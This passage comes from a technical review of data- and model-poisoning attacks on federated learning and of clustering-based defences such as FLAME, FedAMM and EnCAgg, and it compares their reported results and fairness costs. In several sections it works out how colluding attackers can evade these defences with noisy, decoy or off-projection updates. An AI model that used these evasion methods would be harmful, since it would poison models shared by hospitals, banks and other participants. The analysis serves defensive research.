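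Lai and colleagues also claim that CollaPois evades clustering. They cite statistical tests that found no significant difference between malicious and honest updates in average angle, variance or distribution, and gave a malicious update a 3.5% chance of counting as an outlier. These tests compare each malicious update with a background of honest ones. A similarity defence would compare the malicious updates with each other, and CollaPois is clearly vulnerable to this. Within a round, every malicious update is a positive multiple of the same vector, so any two have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Lai and colleagues say that a wider range of ψ scatters the angles, but multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its direction.

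In these experiments, the server would rarely have had two malicious updates to compare in the same round. If it picked each of the 5,600 Sentiment clients with 1% probability, at least two of the 56 hijacked clients would have taken part in only about one round in nine. FoolsGold's running totals would allow comparisons across rounds if the server could recognise clients that return once every 100 rounds on average.

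When honest clients' updates differ widely, attackers can therefore outvote them more easily by sending identical updates, but the server can also spot those identical updates more easily if it compares clients with each other.

#### Which clients catch the backdoor

Some of the training methods in these experiments give each client its own version of the model, so the backdoor can affect clients differently. With FEMNIST under the DP defence, it worked 98.5% of the time for the most affected 1% of honest clients and 31.6% of the time for the least affected half. Lai and colleagues ranked clients partly by attack success, so a gap was inevitable. The difference in the clients' data is more informative. The most affected clients had the mix of labels closest to that of the attackers' data, with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the bottom half. An average over all clients hides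 these differences. In one headline result, hijacking 0.5% of clients opened a backdoor in 15% of honest ones, with a success rate above 70%.

### What exclusion costs honest clients

In the same way, an average can hide the harm a defence does. Suppose 2% of clients have the only examples of a class, and that class makes up 2% of the test data. If the server excludes those clients, accuracy on the class may fall to zero while overall accuracy drops by at most two points. FLAME kept main-task accuracy nearly unchanged on Reddit and CIFAR-10 even though most of the updates it rejected were honest, but we can't tell from accuracy on the whole test set whether some users lost out.

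In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured which clients get rejected under a fairness scheme in which each client multiplies its update by its current error. The scheme gives more influence to clients the model serves badly, but it also makes the neediest honest clients send unusually long updates, as attackers often do. The experiments used three image datasets, one dataset of news articles and seven attacks, with ten honest and four malicious clients in each attacked round. In the table, "neediest" means the fifth of honest updates with the highest error.

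| Defence | Neediest honest updates rejected | The same, under the defence's worst attack | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs (checks length) | 22–36% | 70–92% | 61–69% |
| BOBA (checks for a plausible mixture of classes) | 0–6% | 0–22% | 14–37% |
| FUSE (checks both) | 0–10% | 0–68% | 86–99.8% |

None of these defences clusters updates, so the percentages don't carry over to FLAME or k-means. But they show that a defence can wrongly reject some honest clients' updates much more often than others'. If H-nobs made all four rejections it was allowed per round, it rejected about 15% of all honest updates on CIFAR-10 but 35% of the neediest. BOBA rejected few of the neediest clients' updates, mainly because it rejected very few updates overall. FUSE did much better on both counts, except on the news articles under the "little is enough" attack, where it rejected 68% of the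 neediest honest updates and no malicious ones. FUSE also needs 20 trusted, labelled examples of every class on the server.

Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when the operator overestimates the number of attackers. On MNIST, they kept FUSE set to four rejections per round while reducing the true number of attackers from four to none. Accuracy held steady, but the share of the honest clients' fairness weighting that was retained fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. With fewer attackers to reject, the server rejected honest clients instead, much as two-cluster k-means does in a round without attackers.

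Loosening a defence to protect unusual clients also makes it easier for attackers to evade. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) shows this for edge-case backdoors, which make the model misclassify rare kinds of input that few honest clients have. It found that strict defences could partly stop these backdoors, but only by also excluding honest clients with diverse data. The excluded clients are likely to be the ones with the rare examples that would correct the backdoor.

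Exclusion can also hurt the people or organisations behind the clients. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damaged reputations, exclusion from later projects and, where a system rewards participation, lost payments. It also warns that clients may stop taking part. A hospital with unusual patients could lose its influence on the model and its standing with its partners, who would lose the data they were least able to collect themselves.

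Some defences therefore use evidence beyond the updates. *FedPCA* (2025) sorts clients into three groups using each client's error under the shared model and a score for how dispersed its data are. Clients with common data have low error and high dispersion, those with rare data have high error and low dispersion, and those with mislabelled data have more error than their dispersion would explain. The method targets labelling mistakes, and colluding clients who compute their own measurements could report values typical of honest clients with rare data. Methods that use only the updates are still less reliable when honest clients differ. *FedGuard* (2025), one of several recent defences built for non-IID data, notes that similarity tests and comparisons with trusted data both perform much worse when clients' data differ strongly.

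## Do newer clustering defences hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Recent clustering defences use more information than the direction of updates. Some rely on something the server already trusts, such as a few known clients, a clean start to training or its own dataset. Others depend on attackers resembling each other more than honest clients do. These defences did well in their designers' tests, sometimes even when most clients were malicious. But in each test the malicious clients all ran the same attack, so the results provide little evidence of how the defences would perform against groups that deliberately send different updates.

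### A few clients the server trusts

A server that knows a few honest clients doesn't have to guess from a cluster's size whether it is honest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume that the server knows at least two honest clients and at most half of them. They designed the defence for attackers who poison in some rounds and behave honestly in others, so that the malicious share keeps changing. In each round, the server:

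1. projects the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis;
2. measures the distances between the known honest clients in this plane, and takes one of the shorter distances as its radius;
3. runs DBSCAN, which builds clusters around updates with at least five neighbours within that radius;
4. picks the cluster containing the two honest clients whose distance set the radius or, if they are in no cluster, the nearest one;
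5. removes any member of that cluster that lies more than three radii from every known honest client;
6. repeats the projection and clustering on the remaining updates, including those that belonged to no cluster, and averages the ones that end up in the honest cluster.

Step 5 cuts off chains of updates after three radii, which limits the gradual malicious chains that got past FLAME's filter. In step 6, a small neural network adds made-up updates around the edge of the honest cluster, so that an honest update just out of reach can join through them. The server discards the made-up updates before averaging.

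On CIFAR-10 with 60% of clients malicious, accuracy stayed between 80.4% and 81.5% under three attacks, compared with 81.6% without an attack. FLTrust, which uses the server's own data, reached 79.4% against one of the attacks, but the rival defences fell below 21% in every other case.

The list of trusted clients may explain much of this success. With 60% of the 20 clients malicious, eight were honest, and the server could have known up to four of them. If it had averaged only the updates from those four, no attacker could have influenced the model. Zhang and colleagues don't compare EnCAgg with that simple rule, so it is unclear how much the clustering adds. The stepping stones seem to add little. Removing them reduced performance by about 0.1 percentage points in a test on news recommendation, while removing the projection reduced it by about 0.7.

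### A clean start

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the server learn what honest updates look like during an opening phase of 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server:

1. takes the last-layer gradient from every client and computes the cosine similarities between them;
2. splits the clients into two clusters with k-means, and treats the larger, denser one as honest;
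3. records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that cluster.

At the end of the phase, the server averages these records to get a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. From then on, it accepts a client with similarity score s only if

$$\frac{|s - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

where z is a limit that the operator sets. Unlike two-cluster k-means, this test can accept everyone when nobody is malicious.

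The defence assumes that no attackers take part in the opening phase. This was true by design in the experiments, where malicious clients joined only after that phase. An operator of a real system would have no such guarantee, and attackers present from the start could shift the baseline.

Sameera and colleagues tested label flipping with 5% to 25% of 50 clients malicious, and measured how often the model still recognised the attacked class. On the network traffic dataset CIC-Darknet2020, with 25% of clients malicious and five opening rounds, the model recognised that class 76.8% of the time with GShield and 0.2% with FLAME. The gap was usually much smaller on images. On Fashion-MNIST with 15 opening rounds, the figures were 94.0% with GShield and 93.7% with FLAME.

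The improvement claimed in the paper's summary, 43% to 65% on the attacked class, matches the gaps between GShield and two of its rivals in a single setting, CIC-Darknet2020 with 5% malicious clients and five clean opening rounds. With FLAME, the model recognised the attacked class only 36% of the time in that setting, but 75% when the share of malicious clients doubled to 10%, so something other than the number of attackers must have affected the results. A longer clean phase didn't reliably help GShield. With 25% malicious clients on the handwritten digits of EMNIST, its accuracy on the attacked class fell from 97.9% with 5 opening rounds to 88.4% with 15.

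GShield also reduces each client to a single score, which leaves attackers some freedom. If any two honest updates have a similarity of 0.5, each is about 45 degrees from their common direction. An attacker can then submit an update 45 degrees from that direction, towards its own goal, that is as similar to honest updates on average as they are to each other. If many colluders submit the same update, their similarity to each other raises their scores, so they would have to vary their updates somewhat to pass.

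### Comparing losses instead of updates

A server with its own labelled data can ignore how updates relate to each other and check how well each client's model performs. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, do this in three steps:

1. The server computes the loss, or error, of every client's model on its trusted data.
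2. It sorts the losses into two groups with k-means, starting from the lowest and highest loss.
3. It averages the models in the low-loss group.

Loss-based clustering needs only one honest client besides the server. With five of ten clients malicious, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 64.9% under label flipping, reversed updates and random noise, compared with 67.0% without an attack. Multi-Krum did about as well in most of the tests, but under label flipping its accuracy fell to 43% on Fashion-MNIST and 50% on MNIST, compared with 89% and 98% for loss-based clustering.

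Attackers can evade this defence by varying how much damage each of them does. Varying the directions of their updates doesn't help, because the server never compares updates. Suppose five honest models have a loss of about 0.5 and five malicious ones a loss of 0.9. K-means separates them. But if one attacker sends a useless model with a loss of 50, that model alone forms the high-loss group, and the server accepts the other four malicious models along with the honest ones. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the same decoy problem for two-cluster k-means applied to updates rather than losses. This problem couldn't appear in the experiments because all five attackers did the same thing in each run.

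A backdoor is also hard to catch this way, since it leaves the model's answers to ordinary inputs unchanged, and none of the three attacks tested was a backdoor. The tests also favoured the defence by using IID client data and giving the server about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, as many as each client had. With non-IID data, honest clients with rare examples could easily land in the high-loss group.

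### Suspecting the tighter group

FLAC and FedAMM need neither trusted clients nor trusted data. Like FoolsGold, they treat similarity between clients as a sign of collusion.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, introduced FLAC. It measures the distance between clients i and j as

$$H_{ij} = \lambda\,(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)) + (1-\lambda)\,(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j))$$

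Here w_i is the client's model, with extra weight on the output layer, v_i is the change in that model over three rounds, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The server then:

1. links all the clients in a minimum spanning tree, cuts the longest link and flags the group whose members are closer together;
2. runs DBSCAN with a radius set at the 60th percentile of the distances, and also flags the cluster that varies most, unless all the clients form one cluster;
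3. removes everyone flagged in either step and clips the remaining models.

Step 1 assumes that attackers are closer to each other than honest clients are. Suppose the server compares only the directions of updates from the four honest clients in the earlier k-means example and the two colluders who send (−1.0, 0.6) and (−0.9, 0.5). The longest link joins the two groups, so the server cuts it and correctly flags the colluders as the tighter group. If the colluders instead send (−0.7, 0.7) and (−1.0, −0.2), the cut falls in the same place, but the honest clients are now the tighter group, so the server flags all four of them.

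FLAC skips the clustering if it has flagged more than half the clients, because Yuan and colleagues consider an attacking majority unrealistic. In the example, the colluders trigger this rule by spreading out, so the server would keep all six clients and get an average of about (0.38, 0.08) instead of (1, 0).

Step 2 might not catch them. Suppose the attackers form one group well away from the honest clients. Once they make up more than about 28% of all clients, over 40% of all pairs consist of an attacker and an honest client. The 60th percentile of the pairwise distances is then the distance between an attacker and an honest client, and DBSCAN will usually merge everyone into a single cluster, which FLAC treats as free of attackers.

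FLAC kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 85.4% and 88.4% under three attacks, compared with 89.2% without an attack. It also did best on seven of eight time-series datasets, such as pedestrian counts, although on one of them its accuracy was only 56.7%, compared with 89.4% without an attack. Removing the tree step cut average accuracy on the time series by 22.8 points, and removing the DBSCAN step cut it by 12.8.

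FLAC's accuracy also depended on training its clients with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, FLAC's average accuracy fell from 63.2% to 46.7%, below that of all five rival defences. If those defences didn't also use Adam, the optimiser could account for FLAC's lead.

### How FedAMM copes with 80% malicious clients

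Gai, Wang and colleagues, in *FedAMM*, aim to stop backdoors even when most clients plant them. Their server:

1. compresses the clients' models with principal component analysis and clusters them by cosine distance, using OPTICS, a relative of DBSCAN that can find clusters of different densities;
2. rates each parameter's importance to a client by multiplying its value by its latest change;
3. compares each client's most and least important parameters with those of the other clients and the shared model, and gives the client a higher score the more they agree;
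4. keeps the cluster with the lowest score;
5. clips and averages its members' updates, then adds noise to the layers that have changed least.

FedAMM doesn't need an honest majority because it chooses a cluster by its members' scores rather than its size. Attackers who plant the same backdoor tend to change the same parameters, and this agreement raises their scores. When they make up 80% of clients, most comparisons are between attackers, which raises their scores further.

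The tests used 100 clients, of which the server sampled 40 per round. This table gives backdoor success with 80% malicious:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.9% | 85.1% | 97.6% |
| FoolsGold | 99.9% | 85.5% | 91.2% |
| FLAME | 99.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| FLTrust | 98.6% | 73.0% | 76.3% |
| FedAMM | 1.1% | 0.3% | 5.5% |

When 90% of clients were malicious, FedAMM kept the backdoor success rate between 3.0% and 5.3%. With 80% malicious clients, its main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.2%, compared with 76.6% under plain averaging, and training took about three and a half times as long.

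FoolsGold failed even though it had withstood a larger majority of sybils in its original tests. The honest clients in those tests, however, had no classes in common.

It is less clear why FedAMM works when attackers are few. When 20% of clients are malicious, most comparisons are between honest clients, which should raise the honest clients' scores instead. The formula in the paper also sums the scores within each cluster, so it would favour the smaller cluster, which would often be the attackers'. FedAMM still reduced backdoor success on MNIST to 0.1% in this setting, so perhaps the code differs from the formula.

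All the malicious clients used the same trigger, a small patch in a fixed place, which is the easiest case for a defence that looks for similar updates. If each attacker planted a different piece of the trigger, as in the distributed attack by Xie and colleagues, their updates might be much less similar. Gai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring fails against random noise when there are few attackers, because the attackers' updates then have nothing in common. The rest of the system limited the damage in that test. With 40% of clients sending noise, FedAMM was 1.8 points less accurate than the best rival on MNIST and 3.8 points less on Fashion-MNIST.

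### One attack at a time

The main evaluations differ in size and malicious share, but none of them mixed attacks.

| Defence | Datasets | Clients | Malicious share | Main result | One attack or several at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCAgg, Zhang and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10, news recommendation | 20 or 50 | 10% and 60% | At least 80.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% malicious | One, though attackers could behave honestly in some rounds |
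| FLAC, Yuan and colleagues | Eight time series sets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Not given with main results | Not given with main results | 85.4–88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | One |
| GShield, Sameera and colleagues | Two network traffic sets, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST | 50 | 5–25% | Attacked class recognised 62–99% of the time | One (label flipping) |
| Loss-based clustering, Kritharakis and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50% | At least 64.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | One |
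| FedAMM, Gai and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20–90% | Backdoor success at most 5.5% with 80% malicious | One, with the same trigger |

EnCAgg comes closest to facing mixed behaviour, because its attackers can switch between poisoning and honest training. But attackers do no harm in the rounds when they train honestly, and those who poison all use the same method. Zhang and colleagues leave combinations of attacks to future work.

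Some tests also had too few clients to show much about groups of attackers. If 10% of 20 clients are malicious, there are only two attackers, which is too few to form several sizable clusters.

All five evaluations use MNIST or related datasets, which can make a defence look better than it is. In the EnCAgg tests, accuracy without a defence was 97.4% on MNIST and 37.1% on CIFAR-10 when 10% of clients ran the "little is enough" attack. Even with 60% of clients malicious, accuracy on MNIST without a defence was 88.8%. These results fit Khan and colleagues' criticism of MNIST, because a defence that did nothing would have appeared to work. None of the five evaluations fine-tuned a large language model, so it is uncertain whether these defences would work in that setting.

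The measures used to evaluate a defence can also be misleading. Yuan and colleagues present FLAC as a defence against backdoors, but they report only the model's accuracy on ordinary test data, which doesn't show how often a trigger would still work.

### Hiding outside the server's view

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack designed against EnCAgg. The attacker knows the defence and every honest update. Because EnCAgg clusters the updates in only two dimensions but averages them in all dimensions, the attacker sends an update that looks honest in those two and deviates in the others.

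EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% of clients malicious and 94.7% with 60%. The dataset isn't named for this test, but these figures are too high for CIFAR-10 and fit MNIST, where accuracy without an attack was 98.6%. With 60% malicious, the best rival reached 76.1%. EnCAgg's results are encouraging, although the attack wasn't very destructive. Plain averaging still reached 73.1%, whereas an existing attack had cut its accuracy to 12.7% on MNIST with the same share of malicious clients.

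A short calculation, not taken from the paper, shows what limits this kind of attack. Suppose a share f of clients all add the same push of length s, in a direction in which honest updates don't vary. This creates a variance of f(1 − f)s² in that direction. If it exceeds λ₂, the variance along the second of the two directions the server examines, the projection will pick up the attackers' direction and expose them. To stay hidden, they can move the average by no more than

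$$fs = \sqrt{\lambda_2\,\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

This limit is a third of the standard deviation along the server's second direction when 10% of clients are malicious, and 1.2 times that standard deviation when 60% are. The limit rises with λ₂, so attackers who split up the work could do more damage. If a few scattered their updates widely along two other directions, the server would examine those directions instead, and the other attackers could shift their updates further without being caught. The server would probably reject the few who scattered, but they would already have raised the limit for the rest. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

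### Small pushes that add up

A filter that checks each round separately can also fail because of the malicious updates it lets through over thousands of rounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) observes that many attacks undo their own effects. On MNIST, it counted how often a malicious update pushed a parameter in the opposite direction from the round before. During roughly the last 1,500 rounds, the attack by Fang and colleagues reversed more than 40% of its pushes and MPAF, the fake-client attack, reversed more than 35%, compared with about 50% for random pushes.

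In the paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker chooses at random whether to raise or lower each parameter and keeps to that choice throughout training. After T rounds, equal-sized changes in the same direction add up to T times one change, while changes in random directions add up to only about √T times one change, a hundredfold difference over 10,000 rounds. The attacker needs no information about honest clients, and adjusts the size of the malicious updates based on how the shared model changes, so that the server doesn't reject them all.

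The experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with 10% of clients taking part in each round. Against FLAME on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate to between 80.7% and 86.6% across six random choices of direction, where guessing would give 90%. Against FLTrust, the error rate was between 88.2% and 90%.

FLAME rejected many of the malicious updates, but on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, it let through about 44%, and Multi-Krum let through 32%. These were enough for the attack to work because they all pushed the model in the same direction. The version of FLAME in these tests compared the clients' complete models, so a version that compared their updates might have caught more. FLDetector, a defence that looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, classified every malicious client as honest.

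In each round of PoisonedFL, all the fake clients send the same update, much like the hijacked clients in CollaPois, and that update isn't designed to copy honest ones. A server that compares clients with each other should therefore find them easily. The paper tests this with a detector that measures how close each client stays to its nearest neighbours over 20 rounds, then sorts the clients into two groups. If the groups are too close together, the detector removes nobody. It identified the fake clients accurately.

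The attackers then added different random noise to each client's update. Detection failed once the noise was about 1.2 times as long as the original update, and the model was still left almost guessing on CIFAR-10. With that much noise, two fake clients' updates have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1.2^2} \approx 0.41$$

This is close to 0.38, the level below which FoolsGold typically gives clients full weight. The noise also makes each update about 1.56 times as long, so a server that clips updates to a fixed length leaves only 64% of the original push. The error rate under clipping was still around 90%, because the attackers had thousands of rounds in which to make up for the weaker push.

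FoolsGold might do better than this detector because it compares running totals of each client's updates. This detector averages the distances between updates, so noise keeps colluding clients apart however many rounds the average covers. In running totals, the noise would partly cancel unless the attackers kept it fixed, and the similarity between two colluding clients would rise to about 0.87 after ten appearances. The paper did not test FoolsGold.

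The paper acknowledges that adding fake clients is much harder when a few verified banks or hospitals train a model together.

### FLAME in other researchers' tests

FLAME is old enough for several other groups to have tested it, and their results show how far a defence's record can depend on who runs the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues reported that FLAME worked as long as fewer than half the clients were malicious. In Gai and colleagues' tests, it began to fail well before that:

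| Backdoor success under FLAME | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2% | 0.2% | 14.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.5% | 51.8% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 22.0% |

Unlucky sampling can explain only part of this. When 40% of clients are malicious, attackers would be a majority of the 40 sampled clients in about 3% of rounds. At 30%, they would almost never be a majority, yet the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST already worked more than half the time.

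Sameera and colleagues found that FLAME was nearly useless against label flipping on CIC-Darknet2020 once 20% of clients were malicious, but competitive with their own defence on Fashion-MNIST. The PoisonedFL attack defeated FLAME on CIFAR-10 when about 17% of clients were malicious.

Two of the three groups that tested FLAME were promoting rival defences and the third was promoting an attack, and a rival's reimplementation may use poorly chosen settings. But the groups used different attacks and datasets, and each found conditions in which FLAME failed even though most clients were honest. The published figures for EnCAgg, FLAC, GShield, loss-based clustering and FedAMM come from their designers, as FLAME's once did, so these defences will probably protect less well in practice than reported.
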